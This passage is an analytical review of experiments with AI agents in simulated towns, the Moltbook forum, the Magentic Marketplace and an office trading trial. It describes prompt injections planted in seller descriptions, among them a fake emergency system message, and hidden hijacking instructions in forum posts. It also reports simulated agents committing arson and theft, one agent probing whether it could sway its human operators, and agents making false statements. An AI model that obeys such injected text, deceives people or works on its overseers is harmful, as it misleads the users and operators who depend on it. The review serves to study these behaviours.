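or about one in four. The three offences also belonged to one quarrel, which makes a clean record even less surprising. The other nine agents in the Claude town kept clean records too, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. But there is a simpler one than new norms, which is that nobody in the Claude town burned Kade's house down. An agent that had learned from its neighbours that theft was normal would presumably have stolen from bystanders as well. Kade stole only from the arsonist. A model with a fixed tendency to retaliate would also be peaceful in one town and steal in the other.

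The Grok agents provide better evidence that neighbours matter, and they changed in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town (10 out of 2,277). Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they describe the Claude pair in the same town as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". The first description fits the data better, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations.

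Even here, the agents' norms may not have changed. Much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation, and an agent that isn't attacked has nothing to retaliate against. The comparison is also between three agents in three roles and ten agents in ten roles.

An agent's model made a larger difference to its violation rate than its neighbours did. In the mixed town, violations made up 4.2% of the Gemini agents' actions and 0.04% of the Claude agents'. Agents on the same model also differed. Among the three Gemini agents, the rate was 7.8% for Flora, 3.1% for Mira and 0.6% for Anchor. Flora and Mira had named each other as romantic partners and set fires together, so their relationship may have mattered as much as the model did.

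The evidence supports a more modest claim than the company's, namely that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, its role and what other agents do to it. Testing an agent alone will therefore miss some of its behaviour, which is a good reason to test agents in mixed groups, as Akkil and colleagues recommend. It is still an open question whether safe agents become unsafe by following the example of others.

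Crimes in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. The plateau also has a simple explanation, which is that seven of the ten agents died, and the blog post links it to those deaths. One of the dead was Mira, which had committed 102 of the 237 violations and then cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Akkil and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that the behaviour had saturated or that the population had developed restraint.

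### What a "punch" tool suggests to a model

The idea of punching came from the agents' instructions. Each agent had a need called Influence, which fell over time. The instructions said agents could restore it by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts or asserting "social dominance" through physical interactions, and punching was the first example listed. The next sentence in the same paragraph described physical violence as criminal.

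The arson tool was described as an extreme crime, with the instruction to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This allows arson for exactly the motives a dramatic character would have, and "your character" is wording used in role-play.

Some roles pushed agents in the same direction. The conflict mediator's task was to "manufacture productive conflict", and the suggested means included physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist's description included "Take what you can". In the Grok town, the first two punches were between the agents with these two roles.

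Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create real moral dilemmas and see which agents would use them. Every town had the same tools and instructions, so the wording can't explain why Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and Claude agents none. But the wording does affect how to interpret that difference. Gemini may have weaker scruples, or it may be more willing to play a part in a drama, in which case it might still behave honestly in real work.

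It is hard to tell whether the agents regarded the town as a game. Their instructions resembled those of a game, since they described the agents as AI agents in "an agent civilization", showed their needs as percentages and mentioned many secrets to uncover. At least one agent, Mira, also knew that people were watching and started to test whether its billboard posts could influence the human operators. An agent that thinks nothing is at stake may behave worse than it would elsewhere, and one that suspects a test may behave better, so it is unclear which way this skewed the results.

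The researchers could easily test this by changing the wording and running the Gemini town again. They could take punching out of the list of ways to gain Influence, or describe arson without mentioning revenge and chaos. If crime fell to near zero, the original total would mostly reflect how Gemini responds to the wording.

### One run of each town

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and report one representative run. They found that the figures varied between runs but the general character of each town did not. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs there were. Suppose the Grok town was run three times and collapsed each time. The 95% upper limit on the chance that a run avoids collapse would be 63%, by the formula used for the lamp shop's clean runs, so the town could still survive more often than not. With five runs, all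 ending in collapse, the limit would still be 45%.

In a comparison of Gemini towns with Grok towns, each town is one observation, even the one with 683 crimes. Those crimes aren't independent, because one punch provokes another, and a single quarrel on the first day may account for dozens of later crimes.

The researchers assigned the paper's labels by judgement, which adds some further uncertainty. They classed the GPT-5-mini town as "dysfunction without governance", which by their definition requires an intact population. But all ten agents in the town had died, which fits their definition of "collapse".

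Akkil and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They do not claim to rank the models, and they present their observations as illustrations rather than causal findings. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive, and they tried only one population size and one set of roles. They also call their measures of crime and governance imperfect proxies. The Grok agents were further handicapped by running on a version of the model that answers without reasoning first. In response to doubts about a single run, the researchers point to the repeats, and they have published the prompts, settings and logs so that others can check the results or rerun the towns.

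The company's blog post is less restrained. It disclaims causal claims about the models but concludes that training alone doesn't seem to constrain agents reliably, and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of future systems. Emergence AI, which Angelo describes as an enterprise AI start-up, sells agent systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the view that agents need more safeguards than model makers provide. That view may still be right, but the experiment didn't test it, because it didn't compare towns with and without such safeguards.

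### Are simulated societies valid?

Researchers have argued about this since Smallville, where the aim was to imitate people. Park and colleagues tested whether the residents were believable by interviewing them and having 100 people rank the answers. Agents with memory, reflection and planning were ranked as more believable than versions that lacked some of these, and than human workers who had written answers in character.

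In a 2025 review of such simulations, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argued that researchers too often treat a believable simulation as a valid one. Five guests turning up at a simulated party looks lifelike, for example, but news of a party may spread quite differently among real people. Larooij and Törnberg also argued that language models make social simulations even harder to check, because nobody can see why an agent did what it did.

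Defenders have answered by comparing simulated people with real ones. In 2024, Park and another group of colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, built an agent from each interview and gave agents and people the same social survey. The agents matched their person's answers about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the agents were roughly 85% as accurate as the people themselves. This is good evidence about individual survey answers, but it doesn't show what would happen if a thousand such agents talked to one another for a month, because small errors in each agent could cancel out or build up.

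Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Emergence World, because its agents represent AI agents and don't have to resemble people. But the towns still need to be similar to the places where companies will use agents. Akkil and colleagues argue that they are, because deployed agents will also run for weeks, accumulate memories and work alongside agents from other companies, and a one-hour test can't reproduce any of this. Unlike the agents in the towns, though, an office agent has an assigned task, doesn't starve and has no tool for attacking other agents. Agents from different owners already meet outside simulations, on the public forum Moltbook.

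Two outside researchers interviewed by Live Science thought the towns were useful, though not for prediction. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University agreed that short tests reveal too little about slow changes in behaviour, but cautioned that open-ended worlds make causes harder to isolate. She described Emergence World as a way to "stress-test a possibility space" rather than a forecast. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of the AI company Pathway, considered such experiments useful for generating hypotheses but not ready to certify anything. In his view, they become science only when researchers can reproduce, perturb and explain what happened.

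Kade's thefts are a good candidate for that treatment. A researcher could run a town of ten Claude agents twenty times on its own and twenty times with an eleventh resident, an ordinary program that burns down houses on a fixed schedule. If the Claude agents stole only from the arsonist, they would be retaliating, but if they began to steal from one another, that would support the company's claim about learned norms, which is so far unsupported.

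## Moltbook: a public forum for AI agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with agents writing posts in communities called "submolts", commenting on each other's posts and voting on them. People can read everything but aren't supposed to post. Schlicht told his AI assistant to build the site and wrote none of the code himself, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

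Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered in the first three days. The site claimed 1.6 million after a week and 2.8 million by March. These figures are a poor measure of how many agents were active, because registering took a single automated request and one person could register thousands. Researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted 120,811 agents that wrote at least one post between 27 January and 9 March.

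### How an agent came to post

Moltbook was built around OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. OpenClaw has a timer, the "heartbeat", which by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a list of recurring tasks. To join Moltbook, an owner gave the agent a link to an instruction file. The agent registered itself and updated its task list so that it would regularly download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it. The owner then confirmed the registration by email and with a post on X.

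The checklist had the agent look at the latest posts and perhaps comment on one or write one. Moltbook first set the interval between visits at four hours, then cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February. Moltbook could change the checklist at any time, and every agent that followed it would pick up the change on its next visit.

Owners had more influence over what their agents wrote. They chose the language model and, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes, could write files that set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. They could also tell the agent what to post, and readers of the forum saw the same kind of post in every case.

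For the first few days, Moltbook left its database open, so anyone could take an agent's access key and post under that agent's name without using an agent. Moltbook took the site offline on 31 January, replaced all the keys and reopened it on 3 February.

Moltbook was therefore not a simulation. In Emergence World, theft cost an agent imaginary credits, whereas OpenClaw agents could read their owners' files and use their messaging apps, as the Associated Press notes in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues found access keys in public posts, along with 12,470 addresses for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, at least 3,529 of which had been used in real transactions. Some posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. Researchers who study Moltbook are observing it in the field and can't reset it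 and run it again.

### A religion, manifestos and a private language

Within two days of the opening, an agent's account announced the Church of Molt, with 63 "Prophet seats" still available. Its religion, Crustafarianism, drew on lobsters and moulting, already the theme of OpenClaw (previously called Clawdbot, then Moltbot). In other posts, accounts declared humanity obsolete, discussed a language people couldn't read, or asked whether agents were conscious. Screenshots spread quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called the forum one of the most incredible things of its kind he had seen, and shortly afterwards called it "a dumpster fire".

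The posts may not reflect any hidden intent on the agents' part. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told NPR, in *Moltbook is the newest social media platform*, that language models are trained on Reddit and science fiction, so they can act like a crazy AI on Reddit. People may also have written the posts themselves or told agents to write them. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the forum.

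### Telling owners from agents

Li, who works at Tsinghua University, tried to separate the two by timing. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while an owner who gives orders by hand will do so at odd moments. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours between posts also averages four hours, but its CoV is about 1.2. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous.

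The data covered 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had written the five posts the method requires. The method classified 15.3% of these agents as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

Li then took six themes that had attracted attention, used keywords to find the earliest post on each, and examined the timing of its author's posts. He also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown, assuming that a theme that depended on human effort would fade when owners had to log their agents in again.

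| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

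Li concludes that people were behind four of the six themes and that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because few agents counted as autonomous in the first place. Only four of the first authors had a known timing. If they had been four agents picked at random, the chance that none was autonomous would have been

(1 − 0.153)⁴ ≈ 0.51

or about one in two. The fall after the shutdown isn't a reliable sign of human effort either. Talk of "my human" fell more than three of the four supposedly human themes did, and Li himself attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Some of these themes may just have gone out of fashion.

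Even if Li is right about who started each theme, most of the content remains unexplained. He counted 14,783 posts and comments about consciousness, and we can't infer who was behind the others from the timing of the first author's posts.

### Why irregular timing doesn't prove much

The larger problem is that an agent can post irregularly without its owner's help. Suppose an agent posts every hour while its owner's laptop is open, from nine to five, and is off for the other 16 hours. Each day it has eight one-hour gaps and one 16-hour gap, which gives a CoV of about 1.8. Li's method would class it as human-influenced, although nobody told it to write anything. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of agents that write about their own workings, agrees with Li that regular timing is good evidence of automation. But it makes the same point about laptops and adds that an agent can visit Moltbook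 and choose not to post.

That choice alone is enough to keep most agents out of the autonomous class. If an agent wakes on a perfect schedule and posts on each visit with probability p, independently of the other visits, its CoV is

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half its visits therefore has a CoV of 0.71. To get below 0.5, it has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

The shutdown may have distorted the figures too. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the times he gives are about 68 hours apart. The first version of his paper, dated 7 February, uses all of an author's posts in the calculation and doesn't mention excluding this gap. If the gap is included, an agent that posted every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after, would have a CoV of 1.9. Moltbook's change of interval from four hours to 30 minutes would also have made agents that followed it look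 erratic.

Li uses the shutdown to validate the method. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after Moltbook reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that human-operated agents returned first. But any agent that had posted before the shutdown now had a long gap in its record, so many would have looked irregular in any case. Li compares the 87.7% with 36.9% for all agents, which matches the first version of the paper, but the overall share in the later version is 54.8%. And since every agent needed a new login, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the posts.

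As further support, Li reported in the first version that agents with irregular timing were somewhat more likely to post promotional content and to belong to X accounts with no followers. Li later found no such association, using more data and a cruder measure of content.

Li's method can also misclassify human-directed posts as autonomous. If an owner writes "praise my new coin on every visit" into an agent's files, the agent will post regularly, and under Li's method regular posts count as autonomous. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, treat irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, typically with bursts of activity too fast for a person.

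Li's evidence of bulk commenting is more convincing. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments he had collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. This is good evidence of coordinated scripts, whoever ran them. It is plausible that people were involved in the religion and the manifestos, but the timing data can't establish it.

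### Did the agents talk to each other?

Agents on Moltbook mostly posted without conversing with one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. About 60% of posts received no comment. Where there were comments, 85.6% of threads contained no reply to a comment, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. Only 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The thread figures may somewhat understate how often agents replied, since the researchers' software missed some of the deeper replies, though they collected 7,243 busy threads again to reduce the problem.

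The checklist explains much of this. An agent that looks at the latest posts, perhaps comments, and moves on has no particular reason to return to an old thread. Moltbook's general guidance encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but voting wasn't an explicit step on the checklist for most of the period, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to see what happened when Moltbook changed them. After it limited new agents to 20 comments and three posts on their first day, the average number of actions that day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After it asked agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the largest community, such posts fell by 83%, but the total number of posts there was falling too, and cryptocurrency's share only went from 40.5% to 35.7%. No group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison, so it is hard to say how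 much of any change was due to the new ones.

Studies disagree about whether agents influenced each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to the agents they interacted with. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. It also found that hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile.

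These results are compatible. When a model writes a reply, its input can include the earlier posts in the thread, so the reply may match their tone even if the agent saves nothing afterwards. A lasting change would require the agent to save something and use it on later visits. It's also possible that some topics provoke hostility from the start and the early posts have little effect.

### OASIS, a simulated social network

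An experiment could separate those two explanations. OASIS, a simulator that Ziyi Yang and colleagues released in 2024, is suited to running one. It imitates X or Reddit with up to a million agents that play human users. Ordinary software stores the posts and votes, a recommendation system selects what each agent sees, and a simulated clock determines when agents are active.

The researchers know each agent's model and profile, and they can change one thing and run the network again. To test whether agents follow the crowd, for example, they gave some comments an initial upvote or downvote and left others alone. Agents were more likely than people to downvote a comment that began with a downvote. On Moltbook, a comment may have received early upvotes because it was better, or because the agent's owner upvoted it from many other accounts.

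OASIS leaves out most of what made Moltbook messy. Its agents have no owners who give them orders or lose interest and switch them off. On Moltbook, 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent more than two days before Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. OASIS agents also have no real passwords or money to attract thieves. A designer could add thieves to the simulation, but would have to guess their number and methods.

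The two are also suited to different questions. The agents in OASIS stand in for people, so researchers can check their behavior against human data. Those on Moltbook were supposed to act as themselves, but it is hard to tell how much they did.

### The cult in SpaceMolt

The same difficulty came up in SpaceMolt, a text-only multiplayer game set in space, in which agents mine, trade, fight and write on a forum. Its maker, Ian Langworth, had Claude write the code and opened the game to the public shortly after Moltbook appeared. The game is a programmed environment with stored state, unlike the improvised worlds of Concordia. Langworth explains in *SpaceMolt* that an agent by default asks its owner how to play, and that the owner can interrupt with new directions at any time.

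When about 700 agents were playing, the game's developers announced that some had started a religion. Gizmodo's *‘Players’ of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion* retells their account. A quest about a mysterious artifact needed at least 20 players in total. Agents apparently thought it needed 20 at once, combined this mistake with a story another agent had written about the quest, and began gathering at the artifact as the "Cult of the Signal".

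A ritual could plausibly start from a misread rule, and that explanation is more specific than any offered for Crustafarianism. But the developers who told the story had a game to promote, and owners could have encouraged the cult. A model given a quest about an unexplained object in a distant star system may also continue in the style of science fiction. The game's records could show which agent posted first and who gathered afterwards, but they might not include what an owner had typed into another program on a home computer.

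### What observers can learn without the prompts

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum, and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, the month before. The forum seems to have stayed busy for some time after the sale. It claimed about 2 million posts at the time of the sale, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analyses more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

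Studies of Moltbook find many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities, such as a small number of posts receiving most of the attention. Agents don't have to behave like people to produce these patterns. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found similar patterns in Moltbook's first three and a half days and pointed out that they can arise from general properties of networks.

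Some findings don't depend on who directed the posts. An access key on a public page is a leak whether the agent published it on its own or misunderstood an order. Counts can also set a rough upper limit on how often agents do something unprompted. Before the shutdown, 0.43% of posts matched Li's keywords for hostility to humans. If the keywords caught most such posts, at most about one post in 230 was hostile without a human prompting it, and possibly none were.

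It is much harder to say which models would write such posts, or under what instructions. Only 1.5% of agents named their model in their profile. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) concludes that no method can tell whether an individual post came from an agent or its owner, and recommends studying the population of posts instead. That approach can describe the forum, but it doesn't show how often autonomous agents write such posts, because an unknown share of the posts came from owners.

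Researchers can partly avoid this problem by sending in their own agents. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers wrote the rules for agents that then used Moltbook. In one set of rules, named "Maverick", they told the agent to post freely without waiting for human input. They know what they told their own agents to do, but they still can't know who is behind the posts those agents read.

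## Magentic Marketplace: a simulated market of buying and selling agents

In a simulated market, unlike on Moltbook, researchers can see every agent's instructions and rerun the experiment with different ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft Research, where 100 agents shop for customers and 300 sell for businesses. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. The researchers invented all the businesses and customers, and no real money changes hands.

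### How an order works

Ordinary software stores the catalogue, delivers messages and records payments, while language models decide what the buyers and sellers do. The five possible actions are searching, sending a message, sending an offer, paying, and checking for new messages. Only buyers can search and pay, and only sellers can send offers.

Suppose a customer wants fish tacos at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for fish tacos and gets a list of restaurants with short descriptions. It asks some of the restaurants' agents about outdoor seating. One answers and sends an offer that lists the dishes and prices. The customer's agent can then pay immediately or keep checking for other offers.

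Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by its utility to the customer, in dollars:

utility = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the requested dishes. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If fish tacos cost $11 on average, a suitable meal is worth $22 to this customer, and three restaurants might compare like this:

| Restaurant | Price | Outdoor seating | Utility |
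|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $9 | No | 0 − 9 = −$9 |
| Sol | $12 | Yes | 22 − 12 = $10 |
| Mar | $14 | Yes | 22 − 14 = $8 |

Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. Because the researchers know every menu, they can calculate the highest possible total, here $10, and what simple rules would achieve. Buying the cheapest tacos without asking about seating gives −$9. Picking at random among all three restaurants gives $3 on average, and picking at random between the two with seating gives $9. Choosing an unsuitable restaurant therefore lowers welfare much more than paying a little too much.

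### How close the agents came to the best result

In the most realistic condition, agents wrote their own searches and paged through the results ten at a time. Agents running on proprietary models, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than both the cheapest-dish rule and a random choice among restaurants with the right dishes. As a group, they did not beat a random choice among restaurants that met every requirement.

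The researchers then gave each agent the three best matches for its request and changed nothing else. GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the optimum. So these agents could question sellers and pick a good offer, and most of their earlier losses came from search. Nobody can make this comparison in Emergence World, because the best possible outcome for a town is unknown.

Small open-weight models varied more. GPT-OSS-20b beat the larger GPT-4o in the restaurant market, while Qwen3-14b sometimes quit before paying or bought from several sellers without any apparent criteria.

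Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times. The repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance within the market, but they give little evidence about markets with other goods. The contractor version is a partial check on whether the results hold elsewhere, though the researchers generated it by the same method.

### More search results, worse choices

An agent could look at many more restaurants before ordering than a person might. Bansal and colleagues varied the number of search results from 3 to 100 to see whether this helps. Microsoft's November 2025 blog post *Magentic Marketplace* gives rounded welfare totals for the restaurant market, where the best attainable total was about 2,200.

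| Model | Welfare with 3 results (share of best) | Welfare with 100 results (share of best) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 (91%) | 1,100 (50%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 (84%) | 1,700 (77%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 (82%) | 600 (27%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 (77%) | 1,350 (61%) |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 (70%) | 1,450 (66%) |

The post's text gives GPT-5's lower figure as 1,400, but its chart shows about 1,100, which fits the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in this test, so it might have done better with its normal settings.

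Most of the extra choices in what the researchers call a "paradox of choice" were probably bad ones. The researchers generated 300 businesses for 100 customers, or three candidates per customer, and designed the orders so that an offer tailored to one customer wouldn't satisfy another. A list of 100 restaurants must therefore have contained many that couldn't fill the order. The test mainly measures how well an agent ignores irrelevant results. An agent choosing from 100 suitable restaurants might do no worse than one choosing from three.

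Contacting more sellers didn't solve the problem. Gemini's agents sent more than 100 messages per customer when they had 100 results, and welfare still fell by a fifth. Claude Sonnet 4 sent only 10 to 15, often to restaurants that didn't serve the dish. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant conversations fill up the model's input and make early offers more likely to be poor. Poor early offers do more damage if the agent tends to accept whatever arrives first.

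### The preference for the first offer

In a separate test, the researchers recorded whether agents accepted the first, second or third offer they received. In Microsoft's published chart, GPT-4o took the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20b 80%. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first offer, taking it 60% of the time in the contractor market and the third offer 13.3% of the time.

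Bansal and colleagues conclude that a business gains a 10- to 30-fold advantage by answering first. The agents' preference for first offers is real, but its size is very uncertain. All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may rest on only 15 purchases. Even in a sample that small, an agent choosing at random would take the first offer at least 14 times only about twice in a million tries. But Claude's ratio of 14 to 1 would depend on a single purchase from the third seller, and a second would have roughly halved it.

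How much a customer loses by taking the first offer depends on the offers. In the taco example, taking Mar's offer costs $2 compared with the best choice, and taking Luna's costs $19. If all three offers are equally good, taking the first costs nothing. This may be why agents came so close to the optimum when the search gave them only good matches, even though they rarely compared offers.

Bansal and colleagues also warn that sellers would compete on speed instead of price or quality. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show sellers doing this, because the simulated sellers couldn't learn from lost sales. A market operator might prevent it by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them in random order. The simulation would be a good place to test this.

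Several studies from 2026 found related effects in other tasks. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where models chose between software tools with identical descriptions, the first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude favoured the second. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, the order of the search results made little difference to GPT-4.1, Gemini or Claude, and only the order of offers mattered. This may be because agents in Magentic Marketplace talk to sellers before choosing, instead of choosing straight from a list.

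*PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats a model's choices as evidence of its preferences only if the model overcomes the first-offer effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the influence of marketing on shopping agents by the price premium it can offset, and also found a strong bias towards the first option. A researcher could measure the first-offer effect in the same way, by making the second offer gradually cheaper until the agent was willing to wait for it. These studies extend the finding to other settings, but they aren't replications of the Microsoft experiment.

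### Sellers who lie

Bansal and colleagues also put false or manipulative text into some sellers' descriptions. Some sellers claimed awards or 50,000 satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive texts were prompt injections, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. One was a fake emergency system message saying that the competitors were under FBI investigation.

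Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. Gemini resisted most tactics, but the strongest injection reduced payments to honest restaurants to 1.6 out of a possible 3. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b often sent every payment to the manipulator when it used injections. Fake awards and reviews were enough to shift payments for GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b.

The stronger models may still be susceptible to marketing, since the fake awards were in capital letters and square brackets, which made them easy to distrust. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested more ordinary advertising copy for an invented brand that competed with a real one of identical specification. Customer testimonials and claims of authority, such as clinical trials, overcame the real brand's advantage 50–73% of the time, while pressure tactics such as scarcity did so only about 10% of the time. With a GPT model,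 authority claims succeeded 15% of the time when they were subtle and 92.5% when they were aggressive.

Real sellers would also adjust their descriptions to whatever worked, but those in Magentic Marketplace couldn't. *Toolflation* (2026) reports that selling agents in a market for software tools spontaneously started to optimise their listings for the buying models, so a market with fixed descriptions probably underestimates manipulation.

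### Project Deal: real goods in an office

The needs, prices and businesses in Magentic Marketplace are synthetic, so its welfare totals can be used to compare agents with one another and with the optimum, but they don't measure any benefit to people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) gives the same warning about its own simulated shoppers, whose payoffs the experimenter made up.

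In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then posted items and haggled in a company messaging channel, where nobody could intervene. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

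Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know which run was real until they had completed a survey.

Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. Someone who made an average number of sales and purchases would have lost roughly $14 by having Haiku as their agent instead of Opus. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales.

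These losses were hypothetical, though. Only one run's deals were carried out, and it was one of the two runs with only Opus agents, so nobody handed over a bicycle at the price a Haiku agent had negotiated. The comparison between models comes from simulated deals, although the goods were real and the agents followed real people's instructions.

Anthropic also concludes, on thin evidence, that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. Average fairness ratings were nearly identical (4.05 and 4.06), but the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If Haiku users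 did badly as both buyers and sellers, their ratings could have cancelled out in the average.

### Which findings can be compared

In both experiments, agents completed trades on their own, and the choice of model affected how well the agents' owners did. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because nobody can calculate the best possible distribution of Project Deal's 500 used items among 69 people whose wishes are only partly known.

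It didn't test the first-offer preference either, because haggling with one seller doesn't show whether a buyer would wait to hear from three, and many second-hand items have only one seller. Its agents did sometimes hold out for a better price. One buyer offered $55 for a folding bicycle with an asking price of $75 and settled at $65, and an Opus seller let several bidders push up the price of a lab-grown ruby.

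Manipulation is also hard to compare, because colleagues in an office have little reason to cheat one another and Anthropic didn't try to make the market adversarial. Agents still made some false statements. For example, one that was arranging a day out with a dog said it had replied slowly because it had just moved into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online.

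The office trial showed that real owners give their agents incomplete instructions. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Magentic Marketplace leaves out this problem because Microsoft's researchers gave each shopping agent a complete description of what its customer needed.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) described a more controlled sequel, in which employees at six offices exchanged books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books agreed with its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. The market fell short of what was possible mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, so an agent that came close to the optimum in Microsoft's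 market could still choose a book its owner liked less.

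## Running a vending business in simulation and in an office

Microsoft's market and Anthropic's office trades gave agents different jobs, so it is hard to tell what the results of one predict about the other. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, has come closest to trying the same job in both simulation and the real world, with its vending business. It published a simulated vending machine in February 2025, and by the end of March Claude was running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

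### The simulated machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charges it a daily fee of $2. The agent has to find suppliers, order by email, set prices, keep the machine stocked and collect the cash. A second agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

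Ordinary software tracks the stock and the money, and a language model plays the suppliers. If the agent writes to a real wholesaler, the program looks up what the firm sells, and GPT-4o replies in the firm's name the next day.

The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a normal price, the usual daily sales and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to price. The program stores these numbers and calculates each day's sales from them:

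sales = usual sales × price effect × day, season and weather × variety

Suppose a cola normally sells ten cans a day at $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales by about 30%, to seven cans. The simulation raises that number on a sunny weekend and then adds some random noise, but it gives customers no way to ask for a discount.

The agent's score is its net worth at the end, counting its cash, the coins still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

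### Five runs and one person

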